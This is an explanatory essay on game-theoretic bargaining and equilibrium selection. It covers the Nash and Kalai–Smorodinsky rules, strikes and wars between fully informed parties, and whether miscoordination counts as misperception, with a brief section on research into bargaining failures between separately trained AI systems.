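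However, the selection depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose both players think the pie is equally likely to have any size between 99 and 101. If Ann asks for 60 and Bob for 39, they are sure to get a deal. If either asks for one unit more, the chance of losing everything rises to 50 percent, so neither does. The same is true of every division of 99 that gives each player at least 2. Nash's approach leads to an equal split only if the players share a suitably smooth uncertainty about the pie's size.

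Hans Carlsson and van Damme introduced a similar idea in 1993, now known as global games, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error. In van Damme's example, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt stag together, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who hunts hare gets x if the other does too, and x + 1 if the other hunts stag. At first, the players consider every x from −1 to 4 equally likely. Each then sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

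If x is below 0, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, and if x is above 3, hare is better. Suppose Ann's estimate of x is just above 0. Bob's estimate is about as likely to be below hers as above it, and if it is clearly below 0 he will hunt stag. Ann therefore gives at least about a 50 percent chance to Bob hunting stag, which makes stag worth at least 2 to her. At a 50 percent chance, hare is worth only about 0.5, so she hunts stag too. Bob can reason in the same way, so both hunt stag at estimates just above 0. The same argument then applies to slightly higher estimates, and it repeats until x reaches 1.5, where a 50 percent chance makes the two options equally good. A matching argument works downwards from 3. The players therefore hunt stag below 1.5 and hare above it, which is the risk-dominant choice in each case. If x is 2, both players know almost exactly that hunting stag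 together would pay each of them 4 and hunting hare together would pay 2, but they still hunt hare.

Both results are relevant to real negotiators, who usually have some doubt about the facts, but they are less helpful to players with complete information. If it is common knowledge between Ann and Bob that x is 2, neither has to consider someone who thinks x might be below 0 or above 3, so the chain of reasoning never starts. Ann would need a reason to choose as if she were slightly uninformed, and a reason to expect Bob to do so in the same way.

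### Symmetry and superrationality

There seems to be a simpler argument for an equal split in the demand game. Ann and Bob are in identical positions, so if both reason perfectly, Ann may conclude that Bob will make whatever demand she makes. The best demand they could both make is 50.

Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". A superrational player looks for the choice that would be best if everyone in the same position made it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means keeping quiet. Frahm (2016) similarly argues in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* that players who know each other's strategies choose them in a coordinated way, so a player cannot consider changing her own strategy while treating the other's as fixed. In his account, this allows rational and selfish prisoners to cooperate, while players who have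 only beliefs about each other may choose independently.

This step is invalid in standard game theory, because Ann's choice does not cause Bob's, even if she is sure that he will reach the same conclusion as she does. If she is sure that he will keep quiet, she still gains by informing. This dispute matters less in the demand game, because demanding 50 is also the best reply to a demand of 50.

Symmetry gives a worse result in Battle of the Sexes, where Ann and Bob have mirrored preferences. If both go to their own favourite event, or both go to the other's, they miss each other. The best common rule is for each to choose their favourite with a probability of 50 percent, so that they meet half the time. This is not an equilibrium, because if Bob is equally likely to be at either event, Ann does better by always going to her favourite, the ballet.

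Harsanyi and Selten's theory must also treat the two players alike, so it selects the mixed equilibrium. With the payoffs in the earlier table, each player goes to their favourite event with a probability of 60 percent. Even if Ann and Bob both know the theory and follow it perfectly, they meet only 48 percent of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 1.2, which is less than the 2 they would get from meeting at their less favoured event.

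### Rival theories

In 1995, Harsanyi proposed a new theory that compares the risks of all the equilibria at once. Unlike the 1988 theory, it ignores which equilibrium pays everyone more. In the 9/8/7 game, the 1988 theory selects stag and the 1995 theory selects hare. Suppose Ann and Bob each look for the theory that a perfect reasoner would use. If Ann follows the 1988 theory and Bob the 1995 theory, she gets nothing and he gets 8. Harsanyi knew every fact about such games both times, so missing information about the payoffs can't explain the change.

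Theories that select the same equilibrium in small games can select different ones in larger games. Consider three hunters who get 100 each if all of them hunt stag, while a hunter who chooses hare gets 35 whatever the others do. In Harsanyi and Selten's risk comparison, each hunter initially gives every other hunter a 65 percent chance of choosing stag. The chance that both others do so is then about 42 percent, so stag is worth about 42, more than hare's 35, and the comparison selects stag. Carlsson and van Damme's method selects stag only if hare gives less than a third of 100, so here it selects hare.

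Two theories that both recommend equal shares in the basic game of dividing a dollar can also give different answers after a small change to the game. Suppose Ann can walk away from the negotiations with 36 cents. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives her $0.60, the square root of 0.36. If 36 cents is instead what she gets when bargaining fails, maximizing the product of gains gives her 68 cents. If Ann demands 68 cents and Bob demands the 40 that Harsanyi and Selten's theory leaves him, their demands total 108 cents.

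Theorists also disagree about whether earlier events should affect the solution. Suppose Ann turns down a sure payoff of 2.5 to play Battle of the Sexes. The fight would pay her at most 2, so Bob may infer that she is going to the ballet, where she can get 3. Game theorists call this forward induction. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out the inference because the remaining game is the same whatever came before it. Under their solution, that game is worth 1.2 to Ann, so Bob should treat her refusal of 2.5 as a mistake and learn nothing from it. Van Damme considers both approaches coherent but incompatible with each other.

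Norde and colleagues reached a more general result in 1996 using a requirement called consistency. Under this requirement, if some players commit to their parts in a game's solution, the remaining players' parts should solve the game that remains. They showed that any equilibrium of any game is part of the only equilibrium of some larger game.

There is a larger game with extra players whose only equilibrium has Ann demanding 60 and Bob 40. A theory that always selects an equilibrium must select that one. Once the extra players have committed to their parts, only Ann and Bob's demand game remains, and consistency requires 60–40 to be a solution there too. The same argument applies to 50–50 and every other split, so a theory that always selects an equilibrium but allows only one split in the demand game violates consistency. A defender of uniqueness can reject consistency, but that means giving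 up a principle that many people would find reasonable.

### Focal points

Thomas Schelling approached the problem through focal points, which are equilibria that people notice for reasons other than their payoffs. Suppose two people each write down "heads" or "tails" and win a prize only if they match. The prize is the same whichever word they match on. In a theory based only on payoffs, the two words are interchangeable, so the players can do no better than choose at random and match half the time. In Schelling's informal trials, most people wrote "heads".

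Swapping the two words doesn't change the payoff table, but it does change which choice is obvious, so no calculation from the table alone could identify the obvious choice. Harsanyi and Selten deliberately excluded this kind of information by requiring the solution to depend only on mathematical structure.

A focal point only has to be the option that each player expects the other to choose, even if it is no better than the alternatives, as in Schelling's New York example.

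Bernheim argued that even a selection technique that always isolated one equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, and that it would describe behaviour only if it captured what everyone already found salient.

This suggests a more modest role for selection theories. Ann and Bob need a shared rule, but it doesn't have to be uniquely correct. If it were common knowledge that they both used Harsanyi and Selten's theory, they would know which equilibrium to expect. A rule that always favoured the older player would work equally well in the demand game.

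A defender of uniqueness might answer that some focal points rest on reasons available to any rational player. The equal split of 100 is the best candidate because it treats identical players identically, but this defence works only if the players are in identical positions.

### Two ways to divide the same gains

When the players' positions differ, theorists often use a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one division for every bargaining problem. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to derive such a rule. A theorist can model the negotiation as a game, as Nash did with his smoothed demand game, or state general properties that any solution should have.

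Kuhn and colleagues list four such properties from Nash's earlier work on bargaining:

- The solution does not depend on the units or zero points that measure each player's utility.
- It is Pareto efficient.
- Removing options that the rule would not have selected does not change the result.
- If the bargaining problem is symmetric, so is the solution.

Only one rule has all four properties. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what they get if they fail to agree.

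In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives the players gains in proportion to the most each could gain. The two rules conflict in a simple example. Ann and Bob can reach any pair of utilities that totals at most 100, but Bob's can't exceed 50. If they disagree, both get zero.

Nash's rule gives each of them 50, for a product of 2,500. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides the gains in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for Ann and 50 for Bob. Ann therefore gets twice as much as Bob, and the efficient outcome with that ratio is 66.7 for her and 33.3 for him.

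| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Each demands the share under the rule that favours them | 66.7 | 50 |

In the last case, the demands total 116.7 and both players get nothing. If each player instead asked for their share under the rule that favours the other player, the demands would total 83.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed.

Bob can defend his 50 by pointing out that without the limit on his utility, the problem would be symmetric and both rules would give each player 50. The limit only removes outcomes in which he gets more than 50, which neither rule would have selected, so he sees no reason for it to change the result. Ann can reply that fairness depends partly on the most each player could get, and her maximum is twice his.

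She can also point to a weakness of Nash's rule. Suppose the players can reach (75, 75), or anything on or below the straight lines from there to (100, 0) and (0, 100). Nash's rule selects (75, 75). If their options improve so that the upper limit is a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), Bob can get at least as much as before, and usually more, whatever Ann gets. Yet Nash's rule now selects (100, 70), and Bob loses 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both players 76.9, so neither is worse off than before.

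Bob can't settle the original dispute by saying that 50–50 is equal, because utility has no natural unit. Each rule gives the same outcome whatever units we use, but the numbers that describe it change. If we double the numbers that measure Bob's utility, Nash's outcome becomes (50, 100) and Kalai and Smorodinsky's becomes (66.7, 66.7), so theirs now looks like the equal split.

### Normative disagreement

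*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies conflicts of this kind between separately trained AI systems. The paper uses "normative disagreement" for cases where the systems' training reflects incompatible standards for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. For example, two companies might independently train negotiating systems, each using its own standard of fairness.

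Whether impartial standards agree on an equilibrium can depend on whether the bargaining problem is symmetric. In an ordinary Battle of the Sexes, the players could use a fair coin that both can see to decide where to meet. Every standard that treats the players impartially recommends this, if such a coin is available. In an asymmetric version, meeting at one concert pays Ann 4 and Bob 1, while meeting at the other pays 2 each. Three impartial standards now recommend different arrangements. Maximizing the total payoff favors the first concert, maximizing the worse-off player's payoff favors the second, and maximizing the product of expected payoffs favors tossing a fair coin between them.

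Impartiality still rules out some outcomes. If the players can have payoffs of either (15, 10) or (1, 11), no impartial standard favours the second, which has a smaller total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off player. But in many asymmetric problems, impartial principles leave several reasonable outcomes.

Stastny and colleagues tested this by comparing small learning systems that had trained together with ones that had trained separately. They used two games with a single obvious form of cooperation and two asymmetric bargaining games. In the first two games, separately trained systems usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than systems trained together even when they shared an impartial standard, and much worse when their standards differed. In one game, a system treated its partner's attempt to follow a different impartial standard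 as cheating and punished it. The systems were far from perfect reasoners, but the experiments assumed that each player knew the other's rewards, so ignorance of those rewards does not explain the failures.

Better reasoners might try to settle which standard is right before they bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers advanced systems that discuss the axioms and adopt a rule both find acceptable. It also points out that each rule favours one side, so choosing between them is another bargaining problem. Ann and Bob may agree on every theorem about the two rules, but she gains 16.7 if they adopt Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and he gains 16.7 if they adopt Nash's.

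## Can fully informed players end up in conflict while predicting each other correctly?

Most of the conflicts so far began with a wrong forecast, as when Ann demands 60 because she expects Bob to settle for 40. Conflict can also occur in equilibrium, when the players' forecasts are right. A correct forecast may only give probabilities, so an outcome Ann thought unlikely can still occur. And when bargaining takes time, both sides can foresee exactly how a long and costly dispute will unfold and still go through with it.

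### Correct odds and an occasional clash

Suppose Ann and Bob divide 100 but may demand only 40 or 60. Ann always gets 40 if she demands it, but if she demands 60, she gets it only when Bob demands 40 and otherwise gets nothing. If Bob demands 60 with probability q, demanding 60 gives Ann 60(1 − q) on average, which equals the certain 40 when q is 1/3. The same is true for Bob, so he is indifferent when Ann demands 60 with probability 1/3. When both probabilities are 1/3, neither player can gain by choosing differently, so the two strategies form a mixed equilibrium.

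| Outcome | Probability | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand 60 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 0 |
| One demands 60, the other 40 | 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 100 |
| Both demand 40 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 80 |

The expected total is 4/9 × 100 + 4/9 × 80 = 80, or 40 for each player. Of the 20 they lose on average, about 11 comes from clashes and about 9 from both asking for too little.

Both players' probabilities are right. Ann, for example, correctly thinks there is a 1/3 chance that Bob will demand 60. If they played 900 times, Bob would demand 60 about 300 times, and they would clash about 100 times. To do better, Ann would have to know how Bob's random choice turns out each time, and she could not learn that from knowing more about the game or his strategy.

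The mixed equilibrium is still a poor one, because if Ann always demanded 60 and Bob always demanded 40, Bob would do as well as before and Ann would gain 20. In the taxonomy of Clifton and colleagues, a clash here is the same kind of failure as the hunters both settling for hare, because in both cases the players are in equilibrium and a better equilibrium exists.

In *Mixed Equilibria in Simultaneous-Offers Bargaining*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2005) study a buyer and a seller who name prices at the same time and trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Even with complete information, this game has inefficient mixed equilibria in which the two can fail to trade.

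One weakness of the example is its fragile equilibrium. If Ann thought Bob had a 32 percent chance of demanding 60, demanding 60 would be worth 40.8 to her and she would always do it, but at 34 percent it would be worth 39.6 and she would never do it. Bob has no reason to keep his probability of demanding 60 at 1/3, since both demands are worth the same to him. Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation, in which the probabilities describe Ann's uncertainty and Bob just makes a demand, avoids this difficulty, but there may then be no true chance of 1/3 for her forecast to match.

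### Why Rubinstein's bargainers agree at once

A clash in the demand game is final, but most negotiators can make another offer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that allowing further offers can remove the selection problem. In his model, two players take turns proposing a division of 100. If the responder accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, the responder makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. A sum received one round later is worth only a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same sum now.

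This game still has many Nash equilibria, because some rest on empty threats. Bob might threaten to refuse anything less than 90, and if Ann believes him, offering 90 is her best reply. But if she offered 60, he would lose by carrying out the threat. Game theorists exclude such cases by using subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' plans to be best replies to each other from every point in the game onwards, including points they never reach.

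Only one division passes this test. In it, the proposer gets a share x. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now, where δ is the discount factor. The proposer therefore offers δx and keeps the rest, so x = 100 − δx, or x = 100/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 and the responder gets 47.4.

No other division is possible in equilibrium. Suppose the proposer's share ranges from m to M across equilibria. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 100 − δm. A responder always accepts more than δM, so m is at least 100 − δM. Together, these bounds imply that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal. The first proposer can work this out and offers the division immediately, and the responder accepts.

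### A strike that both sides foresee

Rubinstein's result makes strikes between well-informed parties hard to explain. The economist John Hicks attributed most of them to faulty negotiation. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) recounts how economists in the 1980s instead explained strikes by private information. In these economists' models, a union strikes to find out whether a firm is as poor as it claims. But a firm that really is poor could open its books and avoid the strike.

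*Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) shows that strikes can occur without private information. Its model adds one decision to the bargaining: after either side rejects an offer, the union chooses whether to strike or keep working under the old contract. If it strikes, both sides get nothing for that round.

Suppose a firm earns 100 a week, and the old contract gives 60 to the workers and 40 to the firm. The two sides take turns making one offer a week, and any new contract lasts indefinitely. Each side values money 1 percent less if it arrives a week later, so the discount factor δ is 0.99. This game has several subgame perfect equilibria, including one with a low wage and one with a high wage.

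In the low-wage equilibrium, both sides expect the union never to strike, so the firm has no reason to pay more than 60. A one-week strike would cost the workers 60 without changing either side's expectations, so the union doesn't strike, and the parties sign at 60.

In the high-wage equilibrium, both sides expect the union to strike whenever the firm rejects its offer, and to keep working whenever it rejects the firm's offer. The union proposes a wage u, and the firm proposes a wage f. If the firm refuses u, it earns nothing for a week and then pays f, so the highest wage it will accept satisfies 100 − u = δ(100 − f). If the union refuses f, the workers get 60 for a week and then u, so the lowest wage they will accept is f = (1 − δ)60 + δu. The solution is u = 80.1 and f = 79.9, and the parties sign at about 80 without a strike.

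The low-wage equilibrium makes the union's threat to strike credible. If the union didn't strike when the firm expected it to, both sides would from then on expect it never to strike, and the wage would be 60. The lower wage would cost the union more than losing one week's pay.

The two peaceful equilibria can now support a strike. Suppose both sides expect a ten-week strike followed by a contract at 70. During the strike, each makes only offers that the other is sure to refuse. If the firm makes a serious offer early, both sides switch to the high-wage equilibrium. If the union makes a serious offer or goes back to work early, they switch to the low-wage equilibrium. The table shows the constant weekly income that would be worth the same as each course.

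| | Workers | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign at 70 immediately | 70 | 30 |
| Strike for ten weeks, then sign at 70 | 63.3 | 27.1 |
| Firm gives in early | about 80 | about 20 |
| Union gives in early | 60 | 40 |

On the first day, the firm would get 27.1 from sitting out the strike and about 20 from trying to end it. The union would get 63.3 from sitting it out and 60 from trying to end it. Both therefore let the strike continue, although both would be better off signing at 70 immediately. Waiting becomes more attractive as the end approaches, so neither changes its mind later. Each side correctly predicts every offer, every refusal and the date of the settlement.

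Such a strike must leave the workers with at least 60 and the firm with about 20, or one of them would give in. It can therefore destroy at most about a fifth of the total value, which limits it to about 22 weeks with these numbers. If the old wage were 40, the high wage would be about 70, and the strike could last about 35 weeks. This fits the original article's lesson, quoted by Chun and colleagues, that strikes can last longer when the old wage is lower and the firm more profitable.

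Exchanging offers faster does not rule out a long strike. If the parties made two offers a week instead of one, each refusal would cost half as much, but the strike could last just as long, with twice as many refusals. Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, also used multiple equilibria in a variation of Rubinstein's model to produce costly delay.

Houba and Wen (2007), in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, found that when the two sides have different discount factors, delay may be better for both than many immediate agreements. For example, an impatient firm may want to keep paying the old wage for a while, and a patient union may accept this in return for a higher wage later.

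Some strikes between fully informed parties happen because there is no peaceful equilibrium to coordinate on, at least among strategies that ignore past behaviour. In a model by Chun and colleagues, the union and the firm each spend money in every round to prepare for a possible strike, and a union that loses a strike dissolves, which ends this spending. Suppose the preparations cost the two sides 10 a round in total and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The costs from the next round onwards are then worth 90 today. If the union has a 50 percent chance of losing, a strike saves 45 on average. Whenever the strike itself costs the two sides less than 45 in total, no division is better for both than striking, so better coordination would not help them.

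### War between fully informed states

In the strike model, only the union can stop work. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) studied war as a bargaining process in which either side can hurt the other. He deliberately made assumptions that favour peace. The states have complete information, both prefer peace to any kind of fighting, fighting brings no direct benefits, and peace is an equilibrium.

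Two states take turns proposing how to divide a continuing flow of benefits. After each refusal, both decide whether to attack before the next offer. Suppose the flow is 100 a month and the states currently share it equally. A state under attack can secure only 20 a month, and when both fight as hard as they can, both get nothing. As before, δ is 0.99.

In one equilibrium, the states keep the equal split and never fight. Another equilibrium is efficient but bad for state A. B attacks whenever A refuses B's offer, but neither side attacks when B refuses A's. A therefore gets only 20 in a month when it refuses, while B still gets its usual 50 when it refuses. A's share in the resulting settlement is about 35, halfway between 20 and 50. Attacking harms B too, but if B failed to attack when it should, the states would return to the equal split and B would lose the 65 it was about to get. A similar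 equilibrium is bad for B.

With these settlements as threats, the states can fight for 20 months and then agree on 50 each, the same split they started with. On the first day, this plan is worth 40.9 a month to each state. A state that tried to make peace early would end up with about 35. So both keep fighting, even though each knows when the war will end and on what terms.

Slantchev contrasts this with the common view that if both sides knew the terms on which a war would end, they would agree to them in advance. Even when states know the final terms, they could still agree on different ones beforehand. Slantchev writes that states may therefore fight from "the fear of settlement".

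The threat is stronger when states can do each other more harm. In the example, where an attack leaves a state only 20 a month, the states can fight for at most about 35 months before returning to the equal split. If a state under attack could secure 40 a month, its worst settlement would be about 45, and the fighting could last at most about 10 months.

Slantchev illustrates the reasoning with the Vietnam War. Under President Johnson, neither side seriously tried to negotiate, and both believed that ending hostilities early would give the other an advantage in the talks. He also discusses Japan, whose military leaders wanted to fight on in 1945 because they hoped that heavy American casualties would bring better terms. They gave up this plan when they realised they could not inflict enough damage. Slantchev admits that his model cannot explain this change of mind. He presents both cases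 only as illustrations, and neither is evidence that fully informed states fight, since the leaders were uncertain about each other's strength and resolve.

### Would rational players renegotiate?

On the first day of the ten-week strike, both sides know that they will sign at 70, so it seems that either could propose signing now and the other should agree. Game theorists turn this objection into a requirement called renegotiation-proofness. Roughly, players should not continue with one equilibrium if they could switch to another that they all prefer. The equilibria that lead to the strike and the 20-month war both fail this requirement.

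The threats that sustain the strike pass this test. The firm has no reason to abandon the equilibrium with a wage of 60 once the parties have switched to it, and the union has no reason to abandon the one with a wage of 80. Both wages are efficient, so no alternative would make both sides better off. The objection therefore holds only if the parties would agree to skip the strike before anyone has triggered a threat.

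To avoid the strike, someone has to make an offer. If the firm offers 70 on the first day, the equilibrium has the union refuse because it now expects 80. Neither the payoffs nor the players' rationality requires the union to treat the offer as an invitation to skip the strike, though that is a natural interpretation, since both sides expected to settle at 70 anyway. If the firm expects the union to hold out for 80, it is right not to offer 70. Renegotiation-proofness assumes that players will move together to an equilibrium they both prefer, much as Harsanyi and Selten had to assume payoff dominance in the Stag Hunt.

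The critic has a stronger case when asking where the union's expectation of 80 comes from. Slantchev suggests that a state may keep fighting because its enemy would treat an early offer as a sign of weakness and demand more. This makes sense when the enemy is unsure how strong the state is. Between fully informed players, an early offer can't reveal hidden weakness, so the enemy would need some other reason to demand more. Slantchev mentions public opinion as one possibility.

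Even if both sides want to skip the strike, they still have to choose a wage. Any wage between 63.3 and 72.9 is better for both than striking for ten weeks. The firm wants a wage near the bottom of this range and the union wants one near the top, so they face the original selection problem again. They may settle on 70 because both already expect it, but each side may also hope to get a better wage in the new talks.

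The economist Eddie Dekel found that in a bargaining game with simultaneous offers, both players do better in some subgame perfect equilibria than in any outcome that passes a stricter test, called stability. If rational players must satisfy the stricter test, they cannot always move to the equilibrium they both prefer. Dekel therefore doubted the practice of selecting equilibria on the ground that everyone prefers them.

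Clifton and colleagues accept that accurate beliefs and expected utility maximisation do not rule out shared bad equilibria, but they consider such equilibria unlikely. One argument for this view is that whatever brings two agents to the same equilibrium, such as discussion or a shared theory, would probably also steer them away from one that both dislike.

This is persuasive for the strike and the war. To carry out the ten-week strike, both sides must expect the same length, the same final wage and the same response to every early offer. Parties who can coordinate on all of that should find it easier to coordinate on signing at once. Chun and colleagues find the threats in such models hard to justify in the real world, and note that a model with so many equilibria predicts almost nothing. Slantchev concedes that this makes his own model hard to test, but his aim was to prove that such a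 war is possible.

The argument is weaker when expectations come from precedent. If past strikes in an industry have always lasted about ten weeks, and companies that settled early always paid more, a union and a firm may share expectations that neither would have chosen. Neither can change these expectations alone, and the first to try may end up worse off.

It is also weaker for the mixed equilibrium in the 40/60 game. As in Battle of the Sexes, a theory that must treat Ann and Bob alike can recommend only the mixed equilibrium, which here carries a 1/9 chance of a clash. Without a shared coin toss to decide who gets 60, or an option to demand 50, Ann and Bob agree perfectly about how to reason and still reach an equilibrium that wastes a fifth of the pie on average.

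## Is a mistaken expectation about the other player's choice a misperception?

In the mixed equilibrium, Ann and Bob each know the probability of each demand the other might make, so it is hard to blame their occasional clashes on misperception. A clash is harder to classify when each demands 60 because each wrongly expects the other to settle for 40. Neither is wrong about the pie, the rules or the other's preferences. Whether their mistake counts as misperception depends partly on what the word means, and writers on conflict use it in at least three ways.

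### False, unsupported and correctable beliefs

A misperception can be a belief that turns out to be false. Ann expects Bob to demand 40, and he demands 60.

It can also be a belief that the evidence did not support, whether or not it turns out to be true. If a dream leads Ann to expect Bob to demand 40, her belief is unsupported even if he does.

A misperception can also be an error that a player would have corrected on learning some fact that was already settled. For example, if Bob has written "60" on a card and sealed it in an envelope before Ann decides, seeing the card would change her demand.

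A belief can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A doctor misled by test results into a wrong diagnosis has a false belief that the evidence supported, and a better test would correct it. A gambler who is certain that the next toss of a fair coin will be heads has an unsupported belief that may well come true. If the coin lands tails, his belief was false, but before the toss there was no result for him to learn.

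### What writers on war mean by the word

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, uses "misperception" broadly, to cover inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments about how others will react to a policy. Ann's expectation fits this definition, since she misjudged what Bob would do. Jervis's earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), also starts from an actor who must predict how others will act and may misjudge both their actions and their intentions.

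Jervis points out that we can judge a perception by how things turned out or by how reasonable it was at the time, and that the two tests often give different results. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the status quo. He was right, and the military officials who disagreed were mostly wrong. But Jervis doubts that Vansittart had better evidence or reasoning than they did. Vansittart said he simply knew the Germans better.

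False beliefs are harder to identify when they are about probabilities. Jervis notes that if someone gives an event a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the judgment may still have been right. For the same reason, a state can lose a war without having misperceived anything. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese army put the chance of winning at 50 percent, and Japan's leaders went ahead because they thought their position would only get worse.

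In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) concentrates on misperceptions of other states' capabilities and intentions. He proposes testing whether a belief was correct, without asking whether it came from the available information or from mental errors. For estimates of the military balance, however, he counts a wrong estimate as a misperception only if leaders also ignored the uncertainties, let psychological, institutional or cultural factors distort the estimate, or were grossly wrong in a way that chance doesn't explain. A footnote in the article excludes mistaken expectations about the future from misperceptions, while allowing that they may be important in their own right. Under that exclusion, Ann's mistaken expectation about a demand Bob has yet to make is not a misperception.

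Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, define misperception more narrowly, as imperfect observation of an adversary's actions. Sparta would misperceive Athens, for example, if a junior Athenian commander acted more aggressively than his leaders wanted and Sparta took this for Athenian policy. They call uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities "mistrust", and say that Jervis's 1976 book on misperception is mostly about mistrust and psychological factors. They use "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the adversary has observed or how much it trusts you.

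None of these three terms describes Ann's mistake. She and Bob know each other's preferences and options. She hasn't observed any of his actions, and neither player has past observations that the other could be uncertain about.

Other writers use "misperception" only for defects of reasoning. *Misperception*, a chapter of an online course text based on Christopher Blattman's account of war, applies the word to biases that come from mental shortcuts. Fearon similarly separates biases and pathologies from explanations of war that assume rational leaders. If misperception means biased reasoning, then by definition ideally rational agents never fight because of it, but this gives us no reason to expect them to avoid fighting.

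### Four conflicts compared

Private information can cause a war. For example, a state can accept a settlement worth 40 or attack a rival whose strength it does not know. Attacking is worth 60 if the rival is weak and 10 if it is strong. Based on sound intelligence, the state estimates an 80 percent chance that the rival is weak, so attacking is worth 50 on average, and the state attacks. The rival turns out to be strong. The evidence supported the state's estimate, but the rival's strength was already fixed when the state chose, and the state would have accepted the settlement had it known.

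In the mixed equilibrium of the 40/60 game, Ann correctly gives Bob a 2/3 chance of demanding 40, but sometimes both still demand 60. If Bob has already rolled a die to make his choice, the result is a fact Ann could learn. If she alone saw it, without Bob knowing, she would demand 60 when he demands 40 and 40 when he demands 60, raising her average payoff from 40 to about 53. If he has not rolled yet, there is no result for her to learn. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) similarly argues about war in general that explaining a single outbreak is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

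Suppose Ann is a seller, Bob is a buyer, and both have read the same record of earlier bargains. In the last ten, six buyers and six sellers demanded 40, and the rest demanded 60. Ann began with a strong impression that buyers give way, which she weighs as heavily as ten more bargains in which nine buyers demanded 40. Combined with the record, that makes 15 out of 20, so she puts the chance that Bob will demand 40 at 75 percent. Bob began with the same impression about sellers and reaches the same figure for Ann. Demanding 60 is the better choice when that chance is above two-thirds, so both demand 60. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, but they started with different priors, the probabilities people hold before seeing the evidence.

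Two players might each be certain that the other will demand 40. The rules, the payoffs and the other player's rationality don't justify that certainty, but they don't contradict it either.

In the table, a belief counts as false if the outcome that the player thought most likely did not happen.

| Conflict | False? | Unsupported? | Correctable by a settled fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War from private information | Yes | No, if the intelligence was sound | Yes, the rival's strength |
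| Clash in a mixed equilibrium | Yes, though the odds were right | No | Only if the other has already made the random choice |
| Clash between players with different priors | Yes | Only if rationality requires one particular prior | Yes, if the other's prior was already fixed |
| Clash between two confident players | Yes | Yes, if certainty needs evidence | Only if the other's expectation or choice was already fixed |

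Someone's best guess was wrong in all four cases, so the first column hardly distinguishes them. The remaining disagreements are about what a player can be required to conclude from the evidence and when another player's choice becomes a fact.

### The case for calling it a misperception

If Ann had known that Bob was going to demand 60, she would have demanded 40 and got 40 instead of nothing. Bob would have done the same if he had known her demand. They clashed because neither knew what the other would demand. In that respect, they are like the state that attacked a strong rival.

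Clifton's classification of costly conflicts gives this argument some support, because miscoordination is one of the few types it lists that require imperfect knowledge of the other player's strategy. So it seems natural to say that players who miscoordinate have got something wrong about each other.

Ann can be mistaken about Bob's choice even when the players move simultaneously. In game theory, moving simultaneously means only that neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. Bob may have sealed his demand in an envelope yesterday, or he may be a computer program whose code already determines what it will demand, even though nobody has run it yet. In both cases, Ann is wrong about something that is already true, and an ordinary observer would readily call her mistaken.

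### Two perfect predictors

An army's current strength does not depend on the enemy's estimate of it, but Bob's demand depends on what he expects Ann to demand.

Suppose both players are perfect predictors. Each predicts the other's demand exactly and makes the best reply to it. Call Ann's demand a and Bob's demand b. Ann predicts b and asks for the rest, so

a = 100 − b.

Bob predicts a and asks for the rest, so

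b = 100 − a.

These are the same equation, a + b = 100. It holds at 50–50, at 60–40, at 99–1 and at every other exact split. (The wasteful equilibrium in which both demand 100 also consists of exact predictions and best replies.)

Perfect prediction therefore rules out both players demanding 60, but neither player can use it to work out which split to expect. Ann can predict only that Bob will demand 100 minus her own demand, but she wanted to predict his demand in order to choose hers.

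She might try to work out Bob's demand by simulating his reasoning. But he is simulating hers, so each simulation contains another, and she has to stop somewhere and guess. Suppose the innermost guess is a demand of 40. The best reply to 40 is 60, and the best reply to 60 is 40, so the answer alternates with each level. If both players stop after one step, both demand 60 and get nothing. If both stop after two, both demand 40 and waste 20. If the innermost guess were 50, every level would return 50. Her conclusion therefore depends on the guess, and thinking through more levels doesn't improve it.

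An outside forecaster faces the same difficulty. Suppose she correctly works out that both players are about to demand 60 and announces it publicly. Each now has a reason to demand 40, so her announcement may well cause the forecast to fail. If she instead announces a 60–40 or 50–50 split, each player has a reason to go along with it, and the forecast can come true because she made it.

In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) makes the related argument that the "correct" belief about a social event depends on the beliefs of the people involved, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. Suppose Ann has good criteria for forming expectations. She can rely on them to predict Bob only if she thinks he uses them too, and she also has to estimate whether he does.

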